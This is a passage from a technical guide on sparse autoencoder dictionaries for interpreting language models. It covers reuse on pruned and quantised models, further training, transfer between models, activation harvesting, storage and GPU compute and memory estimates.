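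Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied official Gemma dictionaries, unchanged, to pruned models. They used the residual stream at layer 12 of both models. The last column shows perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Pruning | FVU | L0 | Model's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
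| | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| | magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| | magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| | magnitude, 30% | 0.369 | 52.9 | 2,359 |
| | magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable on models pruned with Wanda up to 50% sparsity. The Gemma 3 figures only weakly support this. The pruned model's perplexity of 34,020 is a loss of 10.4, compared with 12.5 for guessing uniformly among Gemma 3's roughly 262,000 tokens. Because the model can barely predict text, a low FVU on its activations is little evidence that the dictionary would work on a usable pruned model. At 30% sparsity, magnitude pruning left Gemma 3 with a better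 perplexity than Wanda did, but a worse FVU.

The starting value of 0.011 is also suspicious. The official dictionary reaches it with about 11 latents per token, while the dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues trained on the same model, with 64 latents per token, had an FVU of 0.367. Theirs had far less training data, and they first rescaled every coordinate to the same variance. The most likely reason for the gap is that a few massive activations dominate the variance of the raw vectors. An FVU of 0.024 could then hide much larger errors on everything else. The Gemma 2 rows are more informative, and there 50% Wanda pruning raised FVU by 40%. (The perplexity of 410 for the unpruned Gemma 2 model is far too high, and Borobia and colleagues suspect a mismatch in context length.)

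In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) pruned four models and evaluated unchanged published dictionaries on them with SAEBench, which measures more than reconstruction. In two of its tests, the evaluator sets selected latents to zero. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) checks whether this removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, from a classifier. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether it harms the classifier for one concept without harming the others. The table shows how far the scores, averaged over all layers of Gemma 2 2B, fell after 50% pruning. SparseGPT is a third pruning method, which also takes the inputs into account.

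| Score | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between predictions with and without the dictionary | 2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Explained variance | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| SCR | 36% | 12% | 19% |
| TPP | 71% | 27% | 28% |

Interventions on the latents lost much of their effect after magnitude pruning, even though the first row suggests almost no damage. The damage was greatest in the middle layers (9 to 17 of 26). Pruning these layers' own weights caused the smallest changes, so Gupte, Zhang and Khalili attribute the damage to changes accumulated from earlier layers. A test at one layer therefore doesn't establish that a dictionary at another layer still works.

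They also derive an upper bound on the damage. Let a be the root mean square reconstruction error before pruning and ε the root mean square change in the activations. If the dictionary is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never moves more than L times as far as its input, then

mean squared error after pruning ≤ (a + (1 + L) ε)²

With a = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the error could rise from 0.25 to at most 0.49. The bound explains why pruning methods that keep ε small do less harm. But it doesn't strictly apply to the Gemma dictionaries in the experiments, because a JumpReLU latent jumps from zero to its threshold, and no finite L allows for such a jump.

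The lower SCR and TPP scores have another possible explanation, which is that the pruned model itself represents the concepts less clearly. A dictionary trained on the pruned model would then score badly too. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, made this comparison for Gemma 2 2B after 50% Wanda pruning. These are their results for the residual stream at layer 12:

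| Measure on the pruned model | Original dictionary | Dictionary trained on the pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Loss with the reconstruction (3.125 without) | 3.234 | 3.297 |
| Separating a city's country from its other attributes | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Separating a Nobel laureate's birth country from other attributes | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The retrained dictionary reconstructed activations slightly better but harmed predictions more, with a delta loss of 0.17 compared with 0.11 for the original. The original also did better on SCR and TPP. Retraining therefore does not guarantee improvement, at least when the pruning method is mild and the new training run is less thorough than the publisher's. The losses in this comparison are all multiples of 1/64, the step size of bfloat16 at that magnitude, so differences below about 0.016 would not show up.

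Pruning 25% of the original dictionary's weights left explained variance at 0.867. This could save memory, but it gave no clear advantage over using the dictionary as it was.

### Quantised models

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, often 4 or 8. Rounding to 4 bits is much coarser than rounding to bfloat16, so the negligible effect of bfloat16 noted in the section on choosing a dictionary may not carry over. Both pruning studies by Gupte and colleagues leave quantisation to future work. Until there is direct evidence, the relative shift, FVU and delta loss on local text are the best guides.

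If quantisation is used only to save memory, the quantised model can generate the responses, and the full-precision model can then process them in a separate run that captures the activations. The dictionary then gets the kind of input it was trained on, and the full-precision model needs to be loaded only for the capture. This doesn't work if the aim is to find out what quantisation changed.

### Text unlike the training data

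Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on different parts of the Pile, a large public collection of texts from many sources. Their dictionaries did best on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of generated mathematics problems, and worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. They suggest the mathematics problems are easy because they are formulaic, and Europarl is hard because the training text was mostly English. Someone who wants to study how Gemma 2 handles Finnish or Greek should therefore expect worse results than the published figures, even with the original model.

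Low delta loss on formulaic text can be misleading because the model can often predict an obvious next token from the last few, even when the reconstruction is poor. FVU on the same text and the share kept for a relevant concept help detect a poor reconstruction.

The training text can also determine whether a dictionary captures a specific behaviour. In a second study from 2024, Kissane and colleagues examined the direction that a chat model uses to represent refusal. For this same model, dictionaries trained on chat conversations reconstructed the direction more faithfully, and with fewer latents, than dictionaries trained on the Pile, which contains few examples of refusal.

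### Continuing from published weights

If a published dictionary does not work well enough, it can be trained further in the same way as a new one, except that the encoder, decoder, biases and thresholds start at the published values. Dictionaries with the scaling folded in, like those in Gemma Scope, are easier to train at the normalised scale. Dividing the activations, both biases and the thresholds by the same constant C keeps the same latents active and divides every latent value by C.

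The downloaded file contains no optimiser state, so a high learning rate at the start of further training could undo much of what the dictionary has learned. A short warm-up and a low peak learning rate are safer.

The main advantage over training from scratch, apart from using less compute, is that most latents should keep their meaning. Borobia and colleagues trained several dictionaries on the same model with different random seeds. Fewer than 4% of latents had a counterpart in another dictionary, where counterparts had to be each other's closest match with a cosine of at least 0.7. But when they used the same seed for the original and pruned models' dictionaries, they matched 67% of latents for Gemma 3 1B and 79% for Gemma 2 2B after 30% Wanda pruning. The shared starting point probably explains much of this gap, although they take it as evidence that the comparison measures the effects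 of pruning and not random variation between training runs.

The shared starting point may also explain their most surprising result, that rare latents survived pruning far better than frequent ones. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Rare latents get fewer updates in training, so they may have stayed closer to the values both dictionaries started from.

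After further training, the cosine between each latent's old and new decoder directions shows how much the direction has changed. A cosine below 0.9 is a sensible first cutoff for choosing which labels to check again, but it can miss latents whose meaning has changed through the encoder while the decoder direction stayed the same.

The largest published example of this approach is the set of chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, which were initialized from the base dictionaries and trained further on the chat models' own answers. A latent whose direction changed a lot between a base dictionary and its chat version is a good place to look for the effects of chat training.

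### A short finish on the model's predictions

The usual training loss treats all reconstruction errors of the same size alike. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, adds a second term for the last 25 million tokens of training. This term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

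L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

On each batch, α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, treated as a constant. If the squared error is 1.5 and the divergence is 0.01, α is 150 and both terms contribute equally. The total stays at 1.5, so a sparsity penalty chosen for the earlier training still has about the right strength. The learning rate starts at 0.00005 and falls steadily to zero.

This closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with reconstructions. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat training with both terms from the start at three of four sparsity levels, in about half the time. At the sparsest level, 20 latents per token, it did worse and hadn't fully converged. A small correction to the weights (a rank-2 adapter) achieved more than half of the improvement, which suggests that much of the original error is simple to fix.

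With the extra term, Karvonen estimates that running the model takes about four times as much compute per token as ordinary activation collection, because training needs two forward passes and one backward pass. For Llama-3.1-8B, 25 million tokens would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about four and a half hours at 100 trillion operations per second. The tokens also have to stay in order, because the model needs the whole sequence to make its predictions.

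Better predictions did not always make the latents more useful. In SAEBench tests on dictionaries trained further for 15 million tokens, ReLU dictionaries improved at detecting concepts with single latents but did worse on spurious correlation removal (SCR). TopK dictionaries showed smaller changes in both directions. The further training is therefore a good choice for someone who inserts reconstructions into the model, but its value is doubtful for someone who only reads latents. The experiment also used the same model and source of text throughout, so it doesn't show that 25 million tokens are enough to adapt a dictionary to a fine-tuned model.

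### An add-on dictionary for a new domain

Another option is to leave the published dictionary alone and train a second, much smaller one on what it misses. For each activation from the new domain, the error is e = x − x̂. The small dictionary g learns to reconstruct this error, and the combined reconstruction is

x̂ + g(e)

In the toy example with the third coordinate, the error for (1.2, 1.7, 1.5) is about (−0.05, 0.04, 1.5). Adding one latent with the direction (0, 0, 1) removes nearly all of this error and leaves the old latents and their labels unchanged.

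For Llama-3.1-8B, an add-on with 2,048 latents has 17 million weights, a sixteenth as many as the dictionary in the running example. With eight of them active per token, the average new latent would be active on one token in 256, or about 200,000 of 50 million tokens. Harvesting the layer 15 activations for those 50 million tokens would take about an hour at 100 trillion operations per second. These estimates cover only data and compute, and the add-on's quality would still need testing.

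The error also includes imperfections unrelated to the new domain, and the add-on will learn to correct those too. Running it on general web text shows which latents are specific to the domain. A fair comparison should account for the extra active latents, since a published dictionary with a higher L0 might reduce the error just as much.

### Moving a dictionary between models

A dictionary can't be loaded into a model whose activations have a different length. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) get around this by learning two linear maps between the activations of a small and a large model from the same family, run on the same text. One map goes from the small model's activations to the large model's, and the other goes in the opposite direction. The training loss penalises errors in both directions and encourages each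 map to undo the other.

Write P↓ and b↓ for the matrix and bias of the map down to the small model, and P↑ and b↑ for the map up. To use the small model's dictionary on the large one, a researcher maps the activation down, encodes and decodes it, and maps the result up. All of this folds into a new set of weights:

W_enc′ = W_enc P↓, b_enc′ = W_enc b↓ + b_enc

W_dec′ = P↑ W_dec, b_dec′ = P↑ b_dec + b↑

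The transferred dictionaries performed poorly when used directly, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as high as 0.42 between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. This is partly because the smaller model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the larger model's have 3,584, so the transferred dictionary can't detect or reconstruct anything outside a 2,304-dimensional subspace.

Transferred dictionaries were more useful as starting points. Chen and colleagues moved a dictionary from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m and continued training. It reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less compute than a dictionary trained from random weights, even counting the compute used to train the maps. For narrow dictionaries, training the maps took more compute than it saved. The figures exclude collecting activations from both models, which can take more compute than training the dictionary.

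Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. All four models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the saving for an 8-billion-parameter model is uncertain. A fine-tune of the same model needs no map, because its activations have the same length and the published weights are already a good starting point.

### Choosing between reuse, further training and a fresh start

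The local measurements are enough to decide most cases. The baseline in this table is the original model on general web text, and the cutoffs are rules of thumb.

| Result on the project's model and text | What to do |
|---|---|
| FVU up by less than a tenth, delta loss up by less than 0.02, and at least 90% of the relevant direction kept | use the dictionary as it is |
| Good averages, but the relevant direction is mostly missing | train an add-on, or continue training on text that contains the behaviour |
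| FVU up by between a tenth and a factor of two | continue training on 25 to 50 million tokens and measure again |
| FVU more than doubled | check the setup first, then try further training, and start afresh if it stalls |
| The dictionary has the wrong site, width or L0 for the project | start afresh |

Measuring the model's own loss comes before any of these. If pruning or quantisation has ruined its predictions, no dictionary will help and the model needs replacing.

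Further training is usually worth trying before a fresh start, because 50 million tokens is at most a twentieth of the 1 to 8 billion that a new dictionary for the running example would need. If FVU on held-out text is still falling at the end, more tokens will probably help. If it has levelled off well above the baseline, the starting weights may be limiting the dictionary, and training a new one is the better choice.

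## Collecting activations for training

Training a new dictionary starts with running the model over a large body of text and collecting its activations at one site. Publications usually give the size of this dataset in tokens, which can mean either the number of distinct activations, which limits what the dictionary can learn about, or the total that the optimiser processes, counting repeats. For example, a run that makes 16 passes over 40 million stored activations processes 640 million.

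### How many tokens researchers have used

The smallest sets of activations come from experiments on how little data is enough. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tested sets as small as a few million distinct activations, with many passes over them, from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the site used in the running example. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared 5, 25 and 50 million activations with 500 million, using each activation once.

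Studies that compare many dictionaries tend to train each one on about half a billion tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for the 90 dictionaries in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used a billion tokens for each dictionary, and the large suites used far more.

| Source | Model | Width | Activations processed | Per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
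| Koriagin and colleagues, smallest harvest at this total | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K | 640 million (5 million distinct, 128 passes) | 20,000 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, reduced budgets | Gemma 2 2B | 16K | 5 to 50 million | 300 to 3,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Qwen2.5-3B | 16K | 500 million | 31,000 |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | a model with d = 4,096 | 64K | 1 billion | 15,000 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 16K | 4 billion | 244,000 |
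| | | 32K to 512K | 8 billion | 244,000 to 15,000 |
| | | 1M | 16 billion | 15,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16M | 40 billion | 2,400 |

Model size explains little of this. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), EleutherAI used 8.2 billion tokens for dictionaries on two tiny models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Producing activations from such models takes little compute, so there is less reason to limit the number of tokens.

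The widest dictionaries probably had too little data. Gao and colleagues didn't have the compute to train theirs to convergence. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) applies their rule for GPT-4, that the tokens needed grow as width to the power 0.65, to Gemma Scope. If 4 billion tokens were right for 16K latents, a million latents would need

4 billion × 64^0.65 ≈ 60 billion

and Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries got about a quarter of that. The estimate borrows an exponent from a different model and sparsity rule, so it is only a rough guide.

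### Why wider dictionaries and rarer features need more

A wider dictionary has fewer examples per latent at the same L0. The added latents also tend to track rarer features, because a narrower dictionary already covers the common ones. This table gives the expected number of examples of a feature in harvests of different sizes.

| Feature occurs once in | 1 million activations | 80 million | 500 million | 8 billion |
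|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 80,000 | 500,000 | 8 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 10 | 800 | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 million tokens | 0.1 | 8 | 50 | 800 |

If activations were independent, the probability that a sample of U activations contains no example of a feature with frequency p would be (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, this probability is 61% with 5 million activations and 0.03% with 80 million. The chance of missing a feature is higher in real text because occurrences cluster. An obscure surname may appear ten times in one article and nowhere else, and those ten examples are very similar.

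More passes over the same harvest give the optimiser more chances to fit features that are present. They can't supply one that is absent.

### Distinct activations and repeated passes

Koriagin and colleagues measured how far repeating activations can replace collecting new ones. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 32 at four widths and on three total numbers of activations, counting repeats. For each combination, they varied the number of distinct activations from 1/128 of the total up to all of it, for 96 runs. They then looked for the smallest number of distinct activations that gave an explained variance on held-out text within 0.005 of the best for that width and total.

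| Width | Smallest sufficient harvest, 128 million processed | 640 million processed | 1.28 billion processed | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 8 million | 20 million | 20 million | 0.653 |
| 32K | 16 million | 40 million | 40 million | 0.681 |
| 64K | 16 million | 80 million | 80 million | 0.703 |
| 128K | 16 million | 80 million | 160 million | 0.720 |

The tested harvest sizes double at each step, so the true thresholds could be somewhat lower than these. At the largest total, doubling the width roughly doubles the harvest needed. For 32K latents, processing 1.28 billion activations instead of 640 million raised explained variance by only 0.0007. In the running example, processing about 640 million activations, drawn from 40 to 80 million distinct ones, is therefore enough for good average reconstruction. This is well below the opening section's first guess of 1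 to 8 billion tokens.

The plateau also appeared at layers 5 and 25 of Llama and in three sizes of Qwen3. TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 15 also levelled off at 40 million distinct activations. For JumpReLU, SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends at least 2 billion training tokens, and ideally 4 billion, with the library's default bandwidth, the setting that controls how the thresholds are learned. These figures are total training tokens, including repeats, so a JumpReLU dictionary may need more passes over the same activations without needing more distinct ones.

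To describe the diminishing value of repetition, Koriagin and colleagues convert U distinct activations and a total of N into an effective number of fresh ones:

N_eff = U [1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))], where R = N/U − 1

R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 10 (a made-up figure) and N is 640 million, then with 40 million distinct activations, R is 15 and N_eff is about 350 million. With 5 million, R is 127 and N_eff is only 55 million, close to its upper limit of U(1 + R*). In their fit, R* falls as width to the power −0.526, so doubling the dictionary's width lowers R* by about 30%. The fitted law predicts explained variance with a typical error of 0.0048, about the size of the 0.005 tolerance, so it is better for rough planning than for choosing between similar harvest sizes.

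Explained variance is an average, and a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has almost no effect on it. A plateau at 40 million activations is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has learned rare features. Ghosh and colleagues tested feature learning more directly by matching the latents of dictionaries trained on fewer activations one to one with those of a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a close match at 5 million activations and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference dictionary's at 25 million.

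Some of that mismatch may come from random seeds rather than data. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, changing only the seed reduced the overlap to 30%, so 29% could be close to the ceiling, though the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the models, widths and matching rules differ. The rise from 2% is harder to attribute to anything but data, because Ghosh and colleagues kept the training settings and the number of optimisation steps the same at every data budget.

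More data doesn't improve every measure. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, automated interpretability scores sometimes fell as the data budget grew, and dictionaries trained on less data often showed less feature absorption. Koriagin and colleagues also saw absorption rise with the number of distinct activations at 32K and 64K latents. These results are reasons to test for absorption separately, but not good reasons to collect less data.

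### What one to five million activations can support

With one million distinct activations and 128 passes, Koriagin and colleagues' 32K dictionary reached an explained variance of 0.587, compared with 0.661 when all 128 million were distinct. The 16K dictionary reached 0.580 and the 64K one 0.586, so extra width was almost useless. A harvest this small is good for:

- testing the capture code and the training loop from end to end
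- estimating the mean activation and the scaling constant
- evaluating a dictionary, since a million held-out tokens were enough for Koriagin and colleagues' own measurements
- training a narrow dictionary for common features such as the language of a text

At an L0 of 32, a million activations give about 7,800 examples per latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, and about 1,000 in one of 32,768. A feature may never occur in a small sample of text, so failing to find it there doesn't show that the model lacks it. A small sample is also weak evidence for claims about individual latents, given the 2% match rate at 5 million.

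### Storage

The size of a harvest is

bytes = tokens × d × bytes per number

For Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, each activation takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes.

| Activations at one site | 16 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.2 GB | 16.4 GB |
| 80 million | 655 GB | 1.3 TB |
| 500 million | 4.1 TB | 8.2 TB |
| 8 billion | 66 TB | 131 TB |

Each additional site needs the same amount of storage, so activations for 500 million tokens at all 32 layers would take 131 TB at 16 bits. A model running in bfloat16 produces 16-bit activations, so storing them at 32 bits doubles the space without adding precision. SAELens warns, however, that dictionaries often train poorly in bfloat16. *Beyond Token Scale* stores activations in bfloat16 but keeps the dictionary's weights and the optimiser's state at 32 bits.

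### How Gemma Scope was produced

Lieberum and colleagues ran the Gemma 2 models over text, shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million, and stored them all on hard drives in 32-bit precision, in files of 10 to 20 GiB. Eight billion activations at one site of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 TiB, and the whole project took up about 20 PiB.

They chose storage because they wanted to train many dictionaries on the same activations. The main release covers more than 400 combinations of model, site, layer and width, each at about five sparsity levels, for over 2,000 dictionaries in total. By their estimate, storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage also let them retrain a dictionary with a new sparsity penalty at any time. They would have preferred regeneration if disk space had been limited, if fast reads had been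 impossible, or if they had known every setting in advance.

Reading the data fast enough was the harder problem. With 131K latents, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, the required speed is

4,096 × 3,584 × 4 bytes / 0.045 s ≈ 1.3 GB per second

which agrees with their figure of more than 1 GiB per second for one dictionary. Training five at once from separate reads would need five times as much. They therefore set up servers that each read one slice of the data into a shared buffer, from which all the training jobs for that site took their batches. A job that fell behind could get missed batches on a later loop through the data. The jobs didn't all see the same activations in the same order, which they accepted for the gain in speed.

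At 45 milliseconds per batch, 8 billion activations take about 24 hours. Lieberum and colleagues trained most dictionaries on eight TPUv3 chips and some, especially the widest, on newer TPUv5p chips. For dictionaries with 16K latents, they mainly divided each batch among the chips, and for wider ones they divided the dictionary itself. Because they had scaled the activations at every site to the same average size, one learning rate (0.00007) worked for all runs.

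Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took over 6 × 10²², or about 20 years on one GPU at 100 trillion operations per second. When they announced the release, Lieberum and colleagues put the total at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, which is a similar amount.

Collecting the activations took about a quarter of a percent of the total compute. Running Gemma 2 9B once over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and that one run provides the activations for every site. Regenerating them separately for each dictionary would have taken about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations each time, because an average site requires running half the model. That is more than the 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations needed to train a 131K dictionary.

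### Llama Scope's activation buffer

He and colleagues generated activations during training and never saved them. Their model writes activations into a buffer in memory, and the dictionary trains on random batches from it. With a buffer of one million activations (8.2 GB), sequences of 1,024 tokens and batches of 4,096, the steps are:

1. Run the model on about 980 sequences, up to the chosen layer, and put the activations into the buffer without the special tokens.
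2. Shuffle the buffer.
3. Train the dictionary on 122 batches, which uses up half the buffer, and discard those activations.
4. Pause training and run the model on about 490 new sequences to refill the empty half.
5. Shuffle the whole buffer, so that new activations mix with the remaining old ones, and return to step 3.

A run of 500 million activations repeats this about 1,000 times. (The buffer and batch sizes here are illustrative.)

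With the shuffle, a batch of 4,096 has about four tokens from each of nearly a thousand sequences. Without it, a batch would consist of four complete sequences, and the dictionary would fit four documents at a time. Keeping half the buffer at each refill spreads a document across more batches, since each of its remaining activations has a 50% chance of staying in the buffer.

He et al. report that a single A100 can train a dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter model if the activations are generated during training. They estimate that saving the activations first would have required about 2 TB of storage and read speeds of at least 500 MB per second. In SAELens, `n_batches_in_buffer` controls the size of the activation buffer, and `context_size` and `store_batch_size_prompts` control the length and batch size of the sequences that fill it.

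Generating activations during training is slower than reading them from disk. At 100 trillion operations per second, running the first 16 layers of Llama-3.1-8B produces about 14,000 activations per second, or 117 MB. A disk that reads 500 MB per second supplies over four times as many. Training a second autoencoder of a different width at the same site also requires generating all the activations again.

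### When to store and when to regenerate

Regenerating one terabyte of layer 15 activations, about 122 million of them, takes 2.4 GPU-hours at the same speed, or about $5 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Renting storage costs four times as much, at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, so it saves money only for someone who would otherwise regenerate the data more than four times in a month. Lieberum and colleagues' tenfold saving may therefore not hold for someone renting both storage and GPUs, although a disk the lab already owns is much cheaper than rented storage.

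| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| One dictionary, settings already known | generate into a buffer |
| Several dictionaries at one site, all planned in advance | generate once and train them side by side |
| Repeated experiments with width, L0 or learning rate | store |
| Limited disk space or slow reads | generate into a buffer |
| Average reconstruction matters most | store a small harvest and reuse it |
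| Rare features matter most | generate fresh activations throughout |

Wang and colleagues report training 30 dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B in about 60 hours on two A800 GPUs. They probably trained the dictionaries side by side, because running half the model separately for each one would have required over 90% of the GPUs' rated speed for the whole 60 hours, not counting the dictionary training itself.

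For the running example, storing a small set of activations and reusing it is the most attractive option. Eighty million activations take about 1.6 hours to generate and occupy 655 GB, which fits on one ordinary solid-state drive. Eight passes over them supply 640 million training examples. Generating 640 million fresh activations would take over 12 hours for each dictionary trained separately.

SAELens can save activations with its `CacheActivationsRunner` and train from them later. Both steps must use the same shared settings, such as the model, site and context size.

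### Choosing the text

General web text is the usual choice for a general-purpose dictionary. He et al. sampled SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and papers, keeping the original proportions of each. Koriagin et al. used FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and Wang et al. used the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

If a dictionary is meant for a specialised domain, its training activations should include some from that domain's text, because dictionaries do worse on unfamiliar text. You don't necessarily need to collect more activations overall. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32K latents on 640 million activations, counting repeats, and found that 40 million distinct activations were enough for Python code and 80 million for mathematical text. They tested each dictionary only on its own domain, so these figures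 don't show how much code or mathematics a mixed dataset needs.

Which activations to keep also matters if disk space is short. Ghosh and colleagues got their 50 million by keeping a random tenth of the activations from 500 million tokens of text. This takes as much model compute as keeping them all, but it covers ten times as many documents as 50 million consecutive tokens would. Random selection is a safer default than choosing activations that are as far apart from each other as possible, which they also tried. That method often raised automated interpretability scores, but it made reconstruction worse and favoured activations with large norms.

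### Context length and shuffling

Activations should be collected from contexts about as long as those the dictionary will later be used on. He et al. trained on 1,024-token contexts and then tested on documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. That loss is modest for an eightfold increase in length, but the GPT-2 dictionaries discussed earlier, which Bloom trained on 128-token contexts, did much worse on longer text.

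For a fixed number of tokens, longer contexts mean fewer documents. Eighty million tokens come from about 78,000 passages of 1,024 tokens or 625,000 passages of 128. A length of 1,024 is a reasonable compromise for general use. Wang and colleagues used 2,048. SAELens lists text already tokenised for Llama 3 in contexts of 8,192 tokens, which saves some preparation.

Nobody has established how thorough the shuffle needs to be. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that a perfect shuffle would be no better than their buckets of a million activations, but they didn't test this. For stored activations, an easy improvement is to read from several files at once and shuffle the mixture in memory, in a new order on each pass.

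### Excluded tokens and held-out data

As with a loaded dictionary, special tokens should stay in the model's input, but their activations should be left out of the training data. Otherwise, because the loss is squared error, a large share of training could go to fitting a few very long vectors that hardly vary. He et al. put a BOS token at the start of every document and dropped its activations, along with those of the end-of-text token.

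The held-out set must be separated by document before activations are collected. Randomly splitting a shuffled pool of activations would put neighbouring tokens from the same document in both the training and held-out sets, making the test too easy. Duplicate documents cause the same problem, so the text should be deduplicated before the split. These precautions matter most when training makes repeated passes over the data, because a dictionary that has processed the same 5 million activations 128 times can fit them much better than it fits new text.

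Koriagin and colleagues held out a million tokens, while He and colleagues held out 50 million. A million is enough to measure FVU and L0, but counting dead latents requires at least 10 million. Storing 10 million tokens as text takes 40 MB at four bytes per token, compared with 82 GB for their activations, which the model can compute from the text when needed.

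## Training on GPUs

A training run uses GPU time to produce activations with the language model and to update the dictionary on them. In the running example, the language model takes most of that time, which limits how much time a more efficient training method can save.

### Compute

Harvesting activations takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 16 billion operations per token, or about 7 billion if the forward pass stops at layer 15.

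Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, count six main computations in a dictionary's training step. Two are the forward passes of the encoder and the decoder. The other four find the gradients for the encoder weights, the decoder weights, the latents and the bias that many dictionaries subtract from their input. Each takes 2dm operations per token, so

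training operations per token = 6 × 2dm = 12dm

For d = 4,096 and m = 32,768, this is 1.6 billion. The actual figure can be a little lower, because the bias gradient takes almost no compute if you sum over the batch first. The compute figures in *Group-SAE* by Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) work out to 10dm.

Harvesting and training cost the same when 2N = 12dm, which gives

m = N / (6d) = 8 billion / (6 × 4,096) ≈ 325,000 latents

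If the model stops after layer 15, harvesting activations and training the autoencoder take equal compute at about 142,000 latents. With 32,768 latents, harvesting takes over four times as much compute as training, even with the early stop.

An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but real programs reach only part of that. The estimates below assume 250 trillion, or about 25% utilisation. Earlier sections assumed 100 trillion, which suits the older A100. Goodfire's measurements from August 2026 support a figure of this size. The step times in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* by chanind-goodfire imply 166 trillion operations per second in full precision and 234 trillion in a 16-bit format.

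| 500 million tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Harvest | Training | Total | Price at an assumed $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 latents | 3.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 4.8 hours | $14 |
| 131,072 latents | 3.9 hours | 3.6 hours | 7.5 hours | $22 |
| 1,048,576 latents | 3.9 hours | 28.6 hours | 32.5 hours | $98 |

The wider dictionaries would also need more tokens, so their real cost is higher.

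Reusing stored activations makes the harvest shorter than the training. With 80 million distinct activations and eight passes over them, the harvest takes 37 minutes and the training takes 69 minutes, at a total cost of $5. The disk has to deliver 1.3 GB per second to keep up with the training. At 500 MB per second, the training would take almost three hours.

### Memory

Most recipes use the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. At 32-bit precision, the weight, its gradient and the two averages take 4 bytes each, so training needs 16 bytes per weight. The 268 million weights in the running example therefore take 4.3 GB of memory.

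The batch's latents need memory as well, because a dense training step stores every latent for every token, including the zeros. One copy for 4,096 tokens takes 0.54 GB, and a step holds several copies at once, such as the pre-activations, the latents after the sparsity rule and their gradients. Goodfire's measured peaks fit about eight copies. For a batch of B tokens, this gives

memory in bytes ≈ 16 × 2dm + 8 × 4Bm = 32m(d + B)

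For a dictionary of 262,144 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the formula gives 53.7 GB, and the measured peak was 53.2 GB. Other code may keep more or fewer copies.

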